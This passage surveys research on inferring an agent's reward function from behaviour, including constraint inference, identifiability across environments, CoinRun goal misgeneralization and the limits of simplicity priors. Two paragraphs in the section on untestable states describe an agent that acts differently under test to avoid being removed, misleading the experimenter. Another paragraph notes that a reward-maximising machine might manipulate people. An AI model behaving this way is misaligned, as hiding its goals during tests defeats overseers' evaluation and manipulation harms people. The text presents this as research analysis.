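The probability that the vase is intact is therefore 0.175 if she was indifferent and 1 if she would never break it. A robot that began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now be 85 per cent confident that she cares. If she was indifferent and has made the trip ten times, the probability that the vase is still intact is less than 1 in 30 million.

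The robot doesn't need to see any of her walks. The algorithm, which Shah and colleagues call Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at Alice's feature weights and compute her soft-optimal policy.
2. Consider every sequence of actions, of an assumed length T, that could have led to the current state of the room, and calculate how probable each is under that policy.
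3. For each sequence, calculate how the weights would have to change to make it more probable, as in maximum entropy IRL. Average these changes, giving more weight to the more probable sequences.
4. Adjust the weights and repeat.

The robot then adds the inferred reward to the one its designer wrote, weighting the two by relative importance. Shah and colleagues compared this method with using the written reward alone and with two methods that penalise the robot for changing its surroundings. One penalises any change in the features of the room, and the other penalises making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

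| Task | Written reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a room with a vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| The same, with a moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Collect apples, with a written reward of zero | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Keep the train running, when the written reward omits this | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
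| Cross a room with a vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the train task, the robot with a penalty for any change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. Neither penalty could make a robot collect apples, because it could avoid both by doing nothing. The inference method did better because it could infer that Alice wanted apples collected from the fact that the basket had been empty before she arrived and now held two. In the battery task, one of two batteries was missing and the train was running, so the robot inferred that using up a battery was acceptable.

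The method failed in the last row because Alice would never have gone near the distant vase, so finding it intact was no evidence that she cared about it. The same would be true of a vase in state 2 of the corridor. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started and treated every starting point as equally likely, it considered routes on which she would have broken the vase, and it learned to avoid the vase.

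The assumed length T also matters, because overestimating it strengthens the evidence that Alice was protecting the vase but weakens the evidence that she wanted apples. If she wanted them much, she would have collected more than two in 100 steps. Shah and colleagues also designed these small environments to illustrate the method, with hand-written features and known transition probabilities. A robot in a real house would have to work out for itself that "broken vase" is a feature worth considering.

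*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) places this method in a more general framework. It treats the state of the room as a choice people have made among possible states, so a robot can interpret that state the same way as a demonstration or a correction.

### Prohibitions that explain a detour

An observer who can see Alice take the side passage has stronger evidence. If the observer already knows that she wants to reach state 5 quickly, a natural explanation for the detour is that something prohibits the direct route. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume the reward function is known and look for the constraints that best explain why the agent didn't do better. A constraint can rule out a state, an action or any step with a particular feature.

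In their model, as in maximum entropy IRL, the probability of a path is exp(total reward) divided by the sum of exp(total reward) over all permitted paths. Prohibiting something doesn't change the rewards of the recorded paths, but it removes terms from the sum, which makes the recorded paths more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the paths with the highest combined probability without ruling out any recorded path.

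In the corridor, prohibiting state 4 rules out three of the four paths, with a total probability of 0.825. Prohibiting pauses rules out 0.35 of the probability, and prohibiting state 2 rules out none. The observer chooses state 4, which raises the probability of Alice's path from 0.175 to 1.

When one constraint isn't enough, the algorithm adds more greedily. In each round, it adds the best single constraint and recalculates the probabilities before choosing the next. It stops when another constraint would bring the predicted paths only slightly closer to the recorded ones. After two rounds, the chosen constraints rule out at least 75 per cent as much probability as the best possible pair. This guaranteed minimum falls towards 63 per cent as the number of rounds grows.

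Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9 by 9 grid with 100 simulated paths. The constraints it found were all correct, but it missed a prohibition on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom right corner would hardly ever do that even if allowed. They also analysed other researchers' data on 16 volunteers walking across a room. They learned a reward function from walks through the empty room, then applied the method to walks around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and prohibited three that were clear.

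The method can only infer prohibitions that every recorded path respects. If one volunteer had stepped over a corner of the obstacle, the observer could not have inferred that the corner was off limits.

Many methods must try out prohibited behaviour, or have recordings of it, to learn where the limits are. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) addresses this problem with a method that learns how the environment works from permitted demonstrations alone. The method then generates imaginary variations that would have earned more reward than the demonstrations, and treats these as evidence of what the demonstrator wasn't allowed to do.

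Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, extend constraint inference to agents with different objectives. For example, drivers obey the same speed limits, but some want the fastest road and others the prettiest. Their method assumes a fixed number of types of agent, each with its own reward weights, and one set of constraints that applies to all of them. It repeats three steps:

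1. Calculate the probability that each recorded path came from each type of agent.
2. Refit the weights of each type with maximum entropy IRL, using the paths in proportion to these probabilities.
3. Consider the states that no agent visited, and prohibit the one that most increases the probability of the whole record under all the types together. Continue until the increase falls below a threshold.

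In the main test, ten paths came from simulated agents that liked grass and ten from agents that liked rocks, and neither type could enter water. On a 5 by 5 grid, the mean squared error in the inferred constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Allowing for several types of agent seems to have contributed little to this improvement. In a separate comparison over 50 runs, the error was 0.023 with two types and 0.027 with one, a small difference given how much the results varied between runs. The method also marked some ordinary cells as prohibited only because no agent had visited them.

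### A dislike or a prohibition

A constraint can be written as a sparse negative reward. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) does this with a penalty of 50 for each constrained state, action or feature in a grid where reaching the goal earns 10. An agent may accept such a penalty if the alternative is bad enough, but otherwise it behaves as though the constraint were absolute.

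The same path can therefore fit both a preference and a prohibition. If Alice's reward for arriving in state 5 is 1, as in (a), either a strict prohibition on state 4 or a dislike of it worth at least 0.9 could explain why she takes the side passage. The known reward for state 5 fixes the scale. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a general version for limits on expected costs. Any policy that is optimal under such limits is also optimal without them if one subtracts the costs, with the right weights, from the reward.

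The right penalty depends on the environment, so the two explanations can predict different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose we lengthen the side passage by one cell, which reduces the value of going round to 7.29. If Alice's dislike of state 4 is a penalty of 1, going straight is worth 9 − 1 = 8, so she walks through it. If state 4 is off limits, she still goes round. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to argue that constraints and penalties generalise differently. Whether constraints generalise better depends on why the agent avoided the state. A wall or a law may still apply when the detour gets longer, but someone who dislikes mud will walk through it once the detour is long enough.

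Alice may also like the side passage. A reward of 0.5 for each of its two cells would raise its value to 9.05, enough to explain the detour without any dislike or prohibition. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that methods in this field generally avoid the ambiguity by assuming that the rewards are known and looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. This is again a preference for sparsity, applied here to constraints.

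### Acting when several reward functions remain possible

A robot may have to act before anyone has specified the missing rewards. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start from a set of possible reward functions, which might come from a user's stated limits, answers to questions or observed behaviour. Sometimes the same policy is best under every reward function in the set. For example, if the robot knows only that breaking the vase is worth between −2 and −1, going straight is worth at most 8, so the side passage is best whatever the exact value.

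If the range is −2 to 2, the possible reward functions have different best policies, so the robot needs a rule for choosing a policy. Regan and Boutilier recommend minimax regret. A policy's regret under a reward function is the value of the best policy for that function minus the value of the chosen policy. Minimax regret selects the policy whose largest regret across the possible reward functions is smallest. The table compares this rule with two others; the average assumes that all values in the range are equally likely.

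| Rule | Going straight | Side passage | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | 9 | 8.1 | straight |
| Highest worst-case value | 7 | 8.1 | side passage |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 1.1 | 2.9 | straight |

Going straight has a regret of 1.1 if breaking the vase is worth −2, because the side passage would have been better by that amount. The side passage has a regret of 2.9 if breaking the vase is worth 2. A robot that may choose at random can limit its expected regret to about 0.8 by going straight 72.5 per cent of the time. Regret compares two policies under the same reward function, so it is the same whether that function penalises breaking the vase or rewards sparing it. The recommendation to go straight may still look reckless, because it gives equal weight to the possibilities that the designer wants the vase broken and that the designer wants it kept.

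The best response may be to ask a person about the rewards. Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain reward is at least some number b. In the corridor, it is enough to ask whether the reward for breaking the vase is at least −0.9. If the answer is yes, going straight is best under every reward function that remains, and if it is no, taking the side passage is best. Regan and Boutilier choose questions that are likely to reduce the largest regret, and report that this leads to good policies while most of the reward function is still imprecise.

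### The need for a prior

One objection to all these methods is that they can fill in the missing part of a reward function only by assuming something about it beforehand. This is clearest in inverse reward design, where the posterior for lava is just the prior. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only one thing about the set of possible true reward functions, that the robot has a prior over it and can approximately update that prior. But the result depends heavily on that prior. If it gives no weight to reward functions that penalise lava, planning for the worst case won't keep the robot out of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this could easily happen if the features recorded the colour of the terrain, because a weighted sum of colour values may be unable to express the designer's preferences.

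Other methods make the assumption less obviously. Scobee and Sastry give every constraint they consider the same prior probability, so the result depends on which constraints they consider. If any combination of states and actions could be a constraint, the most probable answer would be that everything the agent didn't do is forbidden. Regan and Boutilier use no probabilities, but the limits of the reward range have a similar effect. If breaking the vase could be worth anything from −5 to 1, the largest regret would be 4.1 for going straight and 1.9 for the side passage, so their rule would choose the side passage and leave the vase unbroken.

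The objection is much weaker where the missing preference could have affected what people did. After Alice has made ten trips past the vase, even a robot that started with odds of a thousand to one against her caring about it should conclude that she does. There is no such evidence for lava that nobody has encountered, or for a vase far from anyone's route. In those cases, the robot has to ask someone or see how people behave when the lava or the vase is in their way.

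## Which further observations tell candidate goals apart

Watching how an agent responds to a new obstacle can also separate goals that its usual behaviour leaves open, if the candidate reward functions lead to different behaviour in the changed environment. Further recordings of the same policy in the original environment can't exclude any reward function in the feasible set, because they all already account for that policy.

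### Two tests in the corridor

Suppose an experimenter builds a wall between states 4 and 5, so that state 4 no longer has a "right", and starts the agent in state 3. In a separate test without the wall, the agent earns an extra 0.1 whenever it arrives in state 3, and staying there counts as arriving again. The reward functions that fitted the old behaviour now make these predictions:

| Reward function | With the wall | With the payment |
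|---|---|---|
| (a) +1 for state 5 | anything | walks to state 5 |
| (c) the state's number | goes to state 4 and stays | walks to state 5 |
| (d) −1 for state 1 only | anything that avoids state 1 | stays in state 3 |
| (e) 0 everywhere | anything | stays in state 3 |
| (f) +1 for the agent's old action | goes back and forth between 3 and 4 | walks to state 5 |

(Under (f), the agent earns a reward only for moving right, and behind the wall it has to step back before it can do so again.)

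The wall can rule out (c) but not (a). If the agent turns back or never goes to state 4, it doesn't have (c). If it goes to state 4 and stays, it may still have (a), because (a) makes it indifferent between its options, so it may do anything. The sixth state from earlier is a better test of (a) against (c), because neither reward function leaves the agent indifferent there. We would also learn more from the wall if the agent were soft-optimal, because it would then choose between its options with equal probability when indifferent.

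Adding a reward of 0.1 per step for staying in state 3 distinguishes (a) from (d). Under (d), the agent was indifferent between staying and walking on, so any added reward is enough to keep it there. Under (a), staying for the added reward is worth 1 in total and walking on is worth 9, so the agent still walks on.

The agent's refusal also shows that its reward function isn't zero everywhere, which adding walls could not show. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the zero reward function fits the behaviour in every experiment that only changes the environment. They group it with changes of scale and added constants as "representational" ambiguity, which they consider superficial. The rest is "experimental" ambiguity, which the right experiments can remove.

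### A second environment or a second discount factor

The policy of a soft-optimal agent leaves one number undetermined per state, the value ν(s). Cao and colleagues showed how a second policy can determine these numbers. Suppose two agents have the same reward function but act in different environments or discount the future differently. Each policy gives a formula for the same reward, so the two formulas must agree:

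λ log π₁(a | s) + ν₁(s) − γ₁E₁[ν₁(s')] = λ log π₂(a | s) + ν₂(s) − γ₂E₂[ν₂(s')],

where E₁ and E₂ average over the next states in the two environments. There is one equation for each state-action pair and two unknowns for each state, which in the corridor makes 13 equations for 10 unknowns. Cao and colleagues call two environments "value-distinguishing" if these equations can leave nothing open except the usual added constant.

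Some of the equations may follow from others, so having enough of them doesn't guarantee a solution. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the condition into one a computer can check. The coefficients of the unknowns form a matrix with 2n columns for n states. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of its columns are independent. When the condition fails, no algorithm can recover the reward function from those two policies.

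The condition often holds. In 100 trials with randomly generated environments of 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was the required 35 every time. On a grid of 100 cells, it was enough to replace the chosen move with a random one 20 per cent of the time in one environment and 40 per cent in the other.

Observing agents with two different discount factors can be enough to tell reward functions apart, even if the environment stays the same. An agent with γ = 0.9 would behave identically under (a) and its shaped version. The simplest second agent to observe is one with γ = 0, which ignores the future. Under (a), all actions in state 3 have the same immediate reward, so a soft-optimal agent with γ = 0 takes each of them a third of the time. The shaped version gives 0 for going right from state 3, −0.9 for staying and −1.71 for going left, so with λ = 1 the same agent would go right 63 per cent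 of the time, stay 26 per cent and go left 11 per cent.

The proof for any two different discount factors is short. Let w₁ and w₂ be changes to ν₁ and ν₂ that keep all the equations true. Comparing two actions in the same state shows that γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ has the same expected next value whatever the agent does. In the corridor, only a constant has this property, so γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ = c. The equations then reduce to w₁ − w₂ = c, and solving the pair gives

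w₂ = c(1 − γ₁)/(γ₁ − γ₂),

which is the same in every state. Only a constant therefore remains open. Rolland and colleagues show that this works in exactly the environments where a single agent would be enough if rewards depended only on states.

The method is also fragile when the discount factors are nearly equal, because the denominator is their difference, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the measured frequencies. Errors are magnified in the same way when two environments are nearly identical, so the pair may pass the rank test and still require an enormous amount of data. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can change the rank, and they calculate by what margin an estimated matrix must pass the test for the result to be trusted.

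A deadline can take the place of a second agent, because an agent faces a different problem when it has little time left than when it has plenty. Cao and colleagues give a sufficient condition for deterministic environments. Suppose the agent can stay put in its starting state, can reach every state within d moves, and has a reward function that doesn't change over time. If the observer knows what the agent receives at the end, the agent's policies over d + 1 steps determine the reward function up to a constant. A corridor agent that starts in state 3 can reach either end in two moves, so three steps are enough. The observer would need many runs to estimate the policy at each step.

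The deadline also avoids a weakness of the two-agent results, which assume that both agents have the same reward function. Two people who differ in patience may well have different reward functions too. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one agent while its environment changes, which they consider especially relevant to economics. The observer then has to assume only that the agent's reward function stays the same and that the agent adapts to the changes.

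### Predicting behaviour without the whole reward function

Watching more agents doesn't help determine how the reward depends on variables that no agent can influence, such as the weather, stock prices, or the time of day in the corridor with a clock. Rolland and colleagues prove that such a variable prevents full identification of the reward for any number of observed agents, even if it behaves differently in each environment.

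An observer who wants to predict behaviour can often ignore this gap, because a bonus that no choice affects does not influence choices. The bonus would matter if the agent could control how long the task lasts. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask when two observed environments are enough to predict an optimal policy in a third. They are enough when a third agent's policy would add no new restriction on the reward function. Otherwise, some reward function that fits the first two agents gives a suboptimal policy in the third environment. This is also a condition on ranks, and an observer who knows the transition probabilities can check it before anyone acts in the third environment.

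One test of this used a grid where the wind pushes the agent one step in a random direction, and each environment had its own mix of wind directions. Observing four agents was enough to predict behaviour under any other mix, and further agents added nothing, though the reward function was never fully identified. In a second test, a simulated firm decided how much to invest while outside factors made its productivity fluctuate. The model had 400 states, so identifying the reward function required a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552. Observing the firm in two environments with mild fluctuations was still enough to predict what it would do when the fluctuations were at least fifteen times as large.

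Knowing the form of the reward function can remove the remaining ambiguity. In the same model, the firm's true reward was a weighted sum of its output, its remaining capital and its investment. Once Rolland and colleagues restricted the candidates to weighted sums of these three quantities, the two environments determined the weights exactly, with no constant left free. That restriction came from an economic theory of firms, and one can't confirm from the policies that the theory lists the right quantities.

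A yes-or-no rank test isn't enough when we have recorded behaviour instead of known policies, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They measure how different two environments are by the angles between the sets of reward changes that behaviour in each can't rule out. If two observed environments differ enough, an approximately correct reward function transfers to any new transition probabilities. With only one observed environment, their guarantee covers small changes to it. They note in their 2026 work on faster rates that earlier results on recovering reward weights assumed that the agent visits all states often enough. The newer results drop that assumption, but their measure of error depends on the environment where the agent acted, so they don't by themselves guarantee transfer.

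### Choosing the experiments

An experimenter who can choose the environments doesn't have to hope that they differ in the right way. Amin and Singh consider strictly optimal agents with rewards on states, and first let the experimenter set the transition probabilities freely. Their procedure has two stages:

1. Let the agent choose between pairs of states, remaining for good in whichever it prefers. A knockout tournament finds the best state, and a second one finds the worst.
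2. For each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. Raise p if the agent stays and lower it if the agent gambles, until it is nearly indifferent.

If the best state has a reward of 1 and the worst a reward of 0, the reward of the state in between equals the value of p at which the agent is indifferent. In the corridor, a single choice between staying in state 4 and taking an even gamble between states 5 and 1 distinguishes (a) from (c). Under (a), the agent gains nothing by staying, so it takes the gamble. Under (c), state 4 has a reward of 0.75, which exceeds the gamble's expected reward of 0.5, so the agent stays.

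One experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. The experiments don't determine the reward's scale or any constant added to it.

Few experimenters can send an agent wherever they like, so Amin and Singh also consider a restricted version in which the experimenter can only build walls in a maze. Their algorithm chooses each new maze by how much of the feasible set it is guaranteed to eliminate, whichever remaining reward function the agent has. They tested it on a 10 by 10 grid where one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The table gives the largest error in any cell's reward.

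| Mazes observed | Largest error |
|---|---|
| One, with the best-performing maze and settings | over 5 |
| 25, chosen at random (the better of two ways) | 0.97 |
| 25, chosen by the algorithm | 0.27 |

The observer could be wrong by more than half the largest reward after seeing one maze, but after 25 chosen mazes it could usually tell the rewards of 1 from the zeros. All the methods used a version of Ng and Russell's linear program, which suits sparse reward functions like the one tested. The comparison between ways of choosing mazes is still fair, but a dense reward function might have taken longer to find.

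In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the experimenter changes the rewards as well. A person has a fixed reward function, unknown to the learner, that covers things like courtesy to other drivers. Each task adds a known reward, such as one for parking the car. The payment in state 3 was a known reward of this kind. If we raise it gradually, an agent with (a) starts to stay in state 3 when the payment passes 0.9, and an agent with (c) when it passes 1.9.

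A single threshold could mislead, because an agent with a little over twice the rewards of (a) would also have a threshold of 1.9. An extra reward in state 4 instead has a threshold of 1 under both (a) and (c), so the two thresholds together distinguish (c) from every rescaled version of (a). The extra rewards have known sizes, so they also fix the scale of the unknown rewards. Amin and colleagues prove that the unknown rewards can then be determined up to an additive constant, and that the number of demonstrations needed grows with log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states.

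If somebody else chooses the tasks, the learner may never identify the reward function, because the same task could come up every time and the learner could keep copying the first demonstration. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes, meaning tasks in which the learner's policy is worse than the person's by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the remaining candidate reward functions and acts on the candidate at its centre. After a mistake, the person's demonstration rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner fits a new ellipsoid around the rest. With five states, one of which has its reward fixed at zero, each mistake shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by about 10 per cent or more. Even if an adversary picks the tasks, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of unknown rewards.

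Other agents are also part of an agent's environment. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which one player, the leader, commits to a plan and the other responds to it. Its main example is a ranger patrol and a poacher. Suppose the rangers guard area A every day. The poacher's choices show how the poacher compares A with a guard and B without one, but not how the poacher would treat B with a guard, which the rangers need to know before they move the patrol.

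Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, if the leader keeps to one fixed plan, no number of observations can guarantee finding a nearly optimal plan with probability above one half. If the leader varies its plan to learn more, its loss compared with the best plan falls in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of interactions, so halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions. No method can improve on this rate in the hardest games.

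### CoinRun

An artificial agent's goal can also stay hidden during training, even though its designers know the reward function. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) demonstrated this with a neural network trained to play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player runs from left to right past obstacles and enemies. The network received a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training.

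The researchers then moved the coin to random places and let the trained agent play without further learning. It still avoided obstacles well, but it often went past the coin and continued to the end of the level. When they placed the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels, the agent ignored it less often.

"Reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both sparse reward functions, so a preference for sparse explanations favours neither. In the original levels they gave reward at the same moment, so no amount of play there could have separated them. Moving the coin tells them apart, as adding a sixth state does in the corridor. An observer who had guessed "reach the end" would have predicted the agent's behaviour in the new levels better than one who relied on the reward function its designers wrote.

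The test still leaves other candidates. In CoinRun the end is always on the right, so "keep moving right" fits the behaviour as well as "reach the end", and telling them apart would require a level that turns back on itself. The theorems about several environments also assume that the agent acts optimally, or soft-optimally, in each of them. But the CoinRun agent applied its network from training to the new levels without working out a new policy, so it may have passed the coin because it had never learned to respond to coins away from the end. Its skill with obstacles rules out a general breakdown, but doesn't show that anything in the network represents the end of the level as a goal.

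### States that no test reaches

Cao and colleagues note that behaviour gives no information about the rewards of states that the agent can't reach. If observers use several environments, each state only has to be reachable in one of them, but some states may be out of reach in all. For example, a mouse in a laboratory maze never meets a hawk, so observers can't learn how it weighs food against that danger by rearranging the walls.

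Other tests are possible but would take too many resources or do too much damage. Amin and Singh give the resources needed to observe an agent as a reason to choose experiments carefully, and their algorithm keeps the number of experiments small. It doesn't account for the damage that a single test can do. To find out whether a household robot cares about a vase, someone has to put a vase where breaking it would be convenient for the robot, and the robot may break it. Nobody would run the equivalent test on a real power station.

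A simulation is easier to set up, but the agent may be able to tell that it is in one. We can model this by labelling each state "test" or "no test". No experiment can reach the "no test" states, so a reward function that gives 1 for state 5 during tests and the state's number at all other times would be indistinguishable from (a) in every test. The rank conditions don't rule this out, because they apply only to states in the observed environments. To exclude such a reward function, an experimenter has to assume that rewards don't depend on testing, or watch the agent when it can't tell that anyone is watching.

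An agent can also behave differently in a test even if its reward function takes no account of testing. Suppose the corridor agent has (c), and the experimenter adds the sixth state to find out. If the agent expects the experimenter to remove it from the corridor for walking on, it stops at state 5, because a reward of 5 at every step is worth 50 and walking on would earn a single reward of 6. The experimenter's model of the environment doesn't include the removal, so the experimenter wrongly concludes that the agent has (a).

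## What can be inferred when the agent is not fully rational

Every method so far needs a model of how the agent turns its reward function into behaviour. Some assume that the agent always takes a best action, and others that it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. People systematically violate both assumptions when they put off unpleasant tasks, misjudge risks and keep up habits they say they regret. An observer could try to infer a person's biases along with their reward function, but without some assumption about the biases, any reward function could explain the behaviour.

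### One policy, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. The observer knows only the policy, π = p(R), and has to work out both parts from it. The argument has four steps:

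1. Behaviour is the joint product of a planner and a reward function.
2. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.
3. Some of the pairs that fit are absurd as descriptions of a person, yet about as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
4. The pairs that people would find reasonable are more complicated than the absurd ones.

Step 2 has a one-line proof, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy. The corridor agent, which goes right and stays in state 5, fits all of these descriptions:

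| Planner | Reward function | What the agent wants |
|---|---|---|
| takes the best action in the long run | +1 for state 5 | to be in state 5 |
| takes the worst action in the long run | −1 for state 5 | to be anywhere else |
| goes right and stays in state 5, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | nothing |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | +1 for whatever the agent does, as in (f) | to do what it does |
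| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent does | to do anything else |

Changing the environment can't show whether an agent maximises R or minimises −R, because both agents behave the same way in every environment. Paying the agent can distinguish them only if the experimenter assumes that payment is good for it. An agent that maximises reward function (a) stays in state 3 once the payment there exceeds 0.9, but so does an agent that minimises the negative of (a) and whose reward is lowered by payments.

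Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) to a helper who wants to act on the agent's behalf. The theorem concerns regret, the value a policy loses compared with the best one. Whatever policy the helper chooses, some reward function compatible with the agent's behaviour gives that policy at least half the largest possible regret.

The choice of planner also determines what counts as manipulation. If a manipulative advert leads someone to buy a product, it may have changed what they want, or it may have made them act against an unchanged reward function. Both explanations predict the purchase. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that maximises expected reward might manipulate people even if it assigns a low probability to their wants really changing, because it could steer them towards wants that are very easy to satisfy.

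### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Take any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour. Its program already contains everything needed to produce the policy, since one can apply p to R. A few more instructions turn this into a different pair, "always follow this policy" with a reward of zero everywhere. Therefore

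K(habit, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of the extra instructions. This holds for every pair that fits, so none of them can be more than c simpler than the habit with no preferences. A similar argument covers the agent that does its worst. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as a penalty and every penalty as a reward. Then (−p, −R) produces the same policy as (p, R), and the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c.

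If the observer halves a pair's prior probability for each extra bit in its program, the habit's prior probability is at least 1/2^c times that of any rival pair. Observing the agent for longer doesn't change this ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

The bound depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the reasonable pair has the shortest program and all the others have very long ones. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing the sign of a reward function, have short programs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't single out the reasonable pair either.

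Step 4 is a conjecture. The argument for it is that a reasonable account of a real person would need a lot of detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner for these people would have to include the size of each effect. The conjecture is plausible for people but seems false for the corridor agent, since "takes the best action and wants state 5" is about as short as any description of its habit. Even without step 4, though, the bound implies that the reasonable pair is at best only slightly simpler than absurd ones.

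The result is less limiting than it seems for an agent that really plans. In a large maze, the shortest program for the agent's habit may compute the quickest route to the exit and follow it. The simplest description then includes the exit, but as part of the planner. A preference for simplicity can therefore reveal a pattern in the behaviour without showing whether it belongs to the agent's wants or its habits.

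Sparsity does worse than general simplicity because it measures only the reward function. If any planner is allowed, the sparsest reward function is always zero everywhere, paired with a planner that follows a habit. Sparsity also can't distinguish liking state 5 from disliking it, because R and −R have the same number of non-zero entries. Ng and Russell's linear program returned "likes state 5" for the corridor only because it also assumed that the agent had strong reasons for its actions, which is an assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann consider limiting the planner's complexity instead, but this also fails. A planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward is very simple, and it fits any policy when paired with a reward function like (f).

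### Assumptions, shared judgements and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that preferences can be inferred only with what they call normative assumptions. These concern what people want or what counts as rational, and observation can't supply them.

Even a weak assumption can rule out many explanations of an agent's behaviour. Suppose only that the corridor agent does better by its own reward function than it would by choosing at random. This rules out the agents that do their worst and the agent with no preferences. It leaves (a), (c), (d) and (f), which also fit if the agent is optimal. The assumption may be wrong for someone with a severe addiction, but it is hard to doubt for most people in most situations.

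Human psychology might supply further assumptions. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Since the argument applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, which a machine could also use. However, the paper cites evidence that people disagree. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and people who considered the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, disagreed about which choice was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Shared assumptions may therefore be enough to infer that a man running after a bus wants to catch it, but not what he would want if he were wiser.

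The observer may also have evidence about how the agent makes its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he would win.

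If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This would settle the question, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Nothing in a human brain is labelled, so the observer would first have to work out what each part represents.

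### A slightly wrong model of the agent

Most researchers accept some assumption about the planner and hope that it is nearly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors do no harm. Let g be the rule that really turns the agent's reward function R* into behaviour, and let f be the rule that the observer assumes. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward function R_h for which

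f(R_h) = g(R*).

The error is harmless if R_h is always equivalent to R*. For some purposes, this means that the two functions have the same optimal policies. A stricter standard is that they rank all policies in the same order, which is the case exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution (changing the rewards for different outcomes of an action without changing their average). Skalse and Abate proved that f tolerates g if and only if the real agent behaves as the assumed kind of agent would with some reward function equivalent to R*. (This requires that f would give an equivalent answer if it were correct.)

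For example, suppose the observer assumes a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1, but the agent really has λ = 2. The observer then infers rewards that are half their true values, which doesn't change the ranking of policies.

The Bayesian method of Ramachandran and Amir assumes an agent that doesn't foresee its own later mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises Skalse and Abate's result that this model leads to the right optimal policies if and only if the agent takes optimal actions most often. This is because the observer always infers that the most frequent action is the best. The model can be quite wrong about the exact frequencies without affecting which policy comes out as optimal. But if someone who would be better off exercising watches television on most evenings, the observer will conclude that television is better for them.

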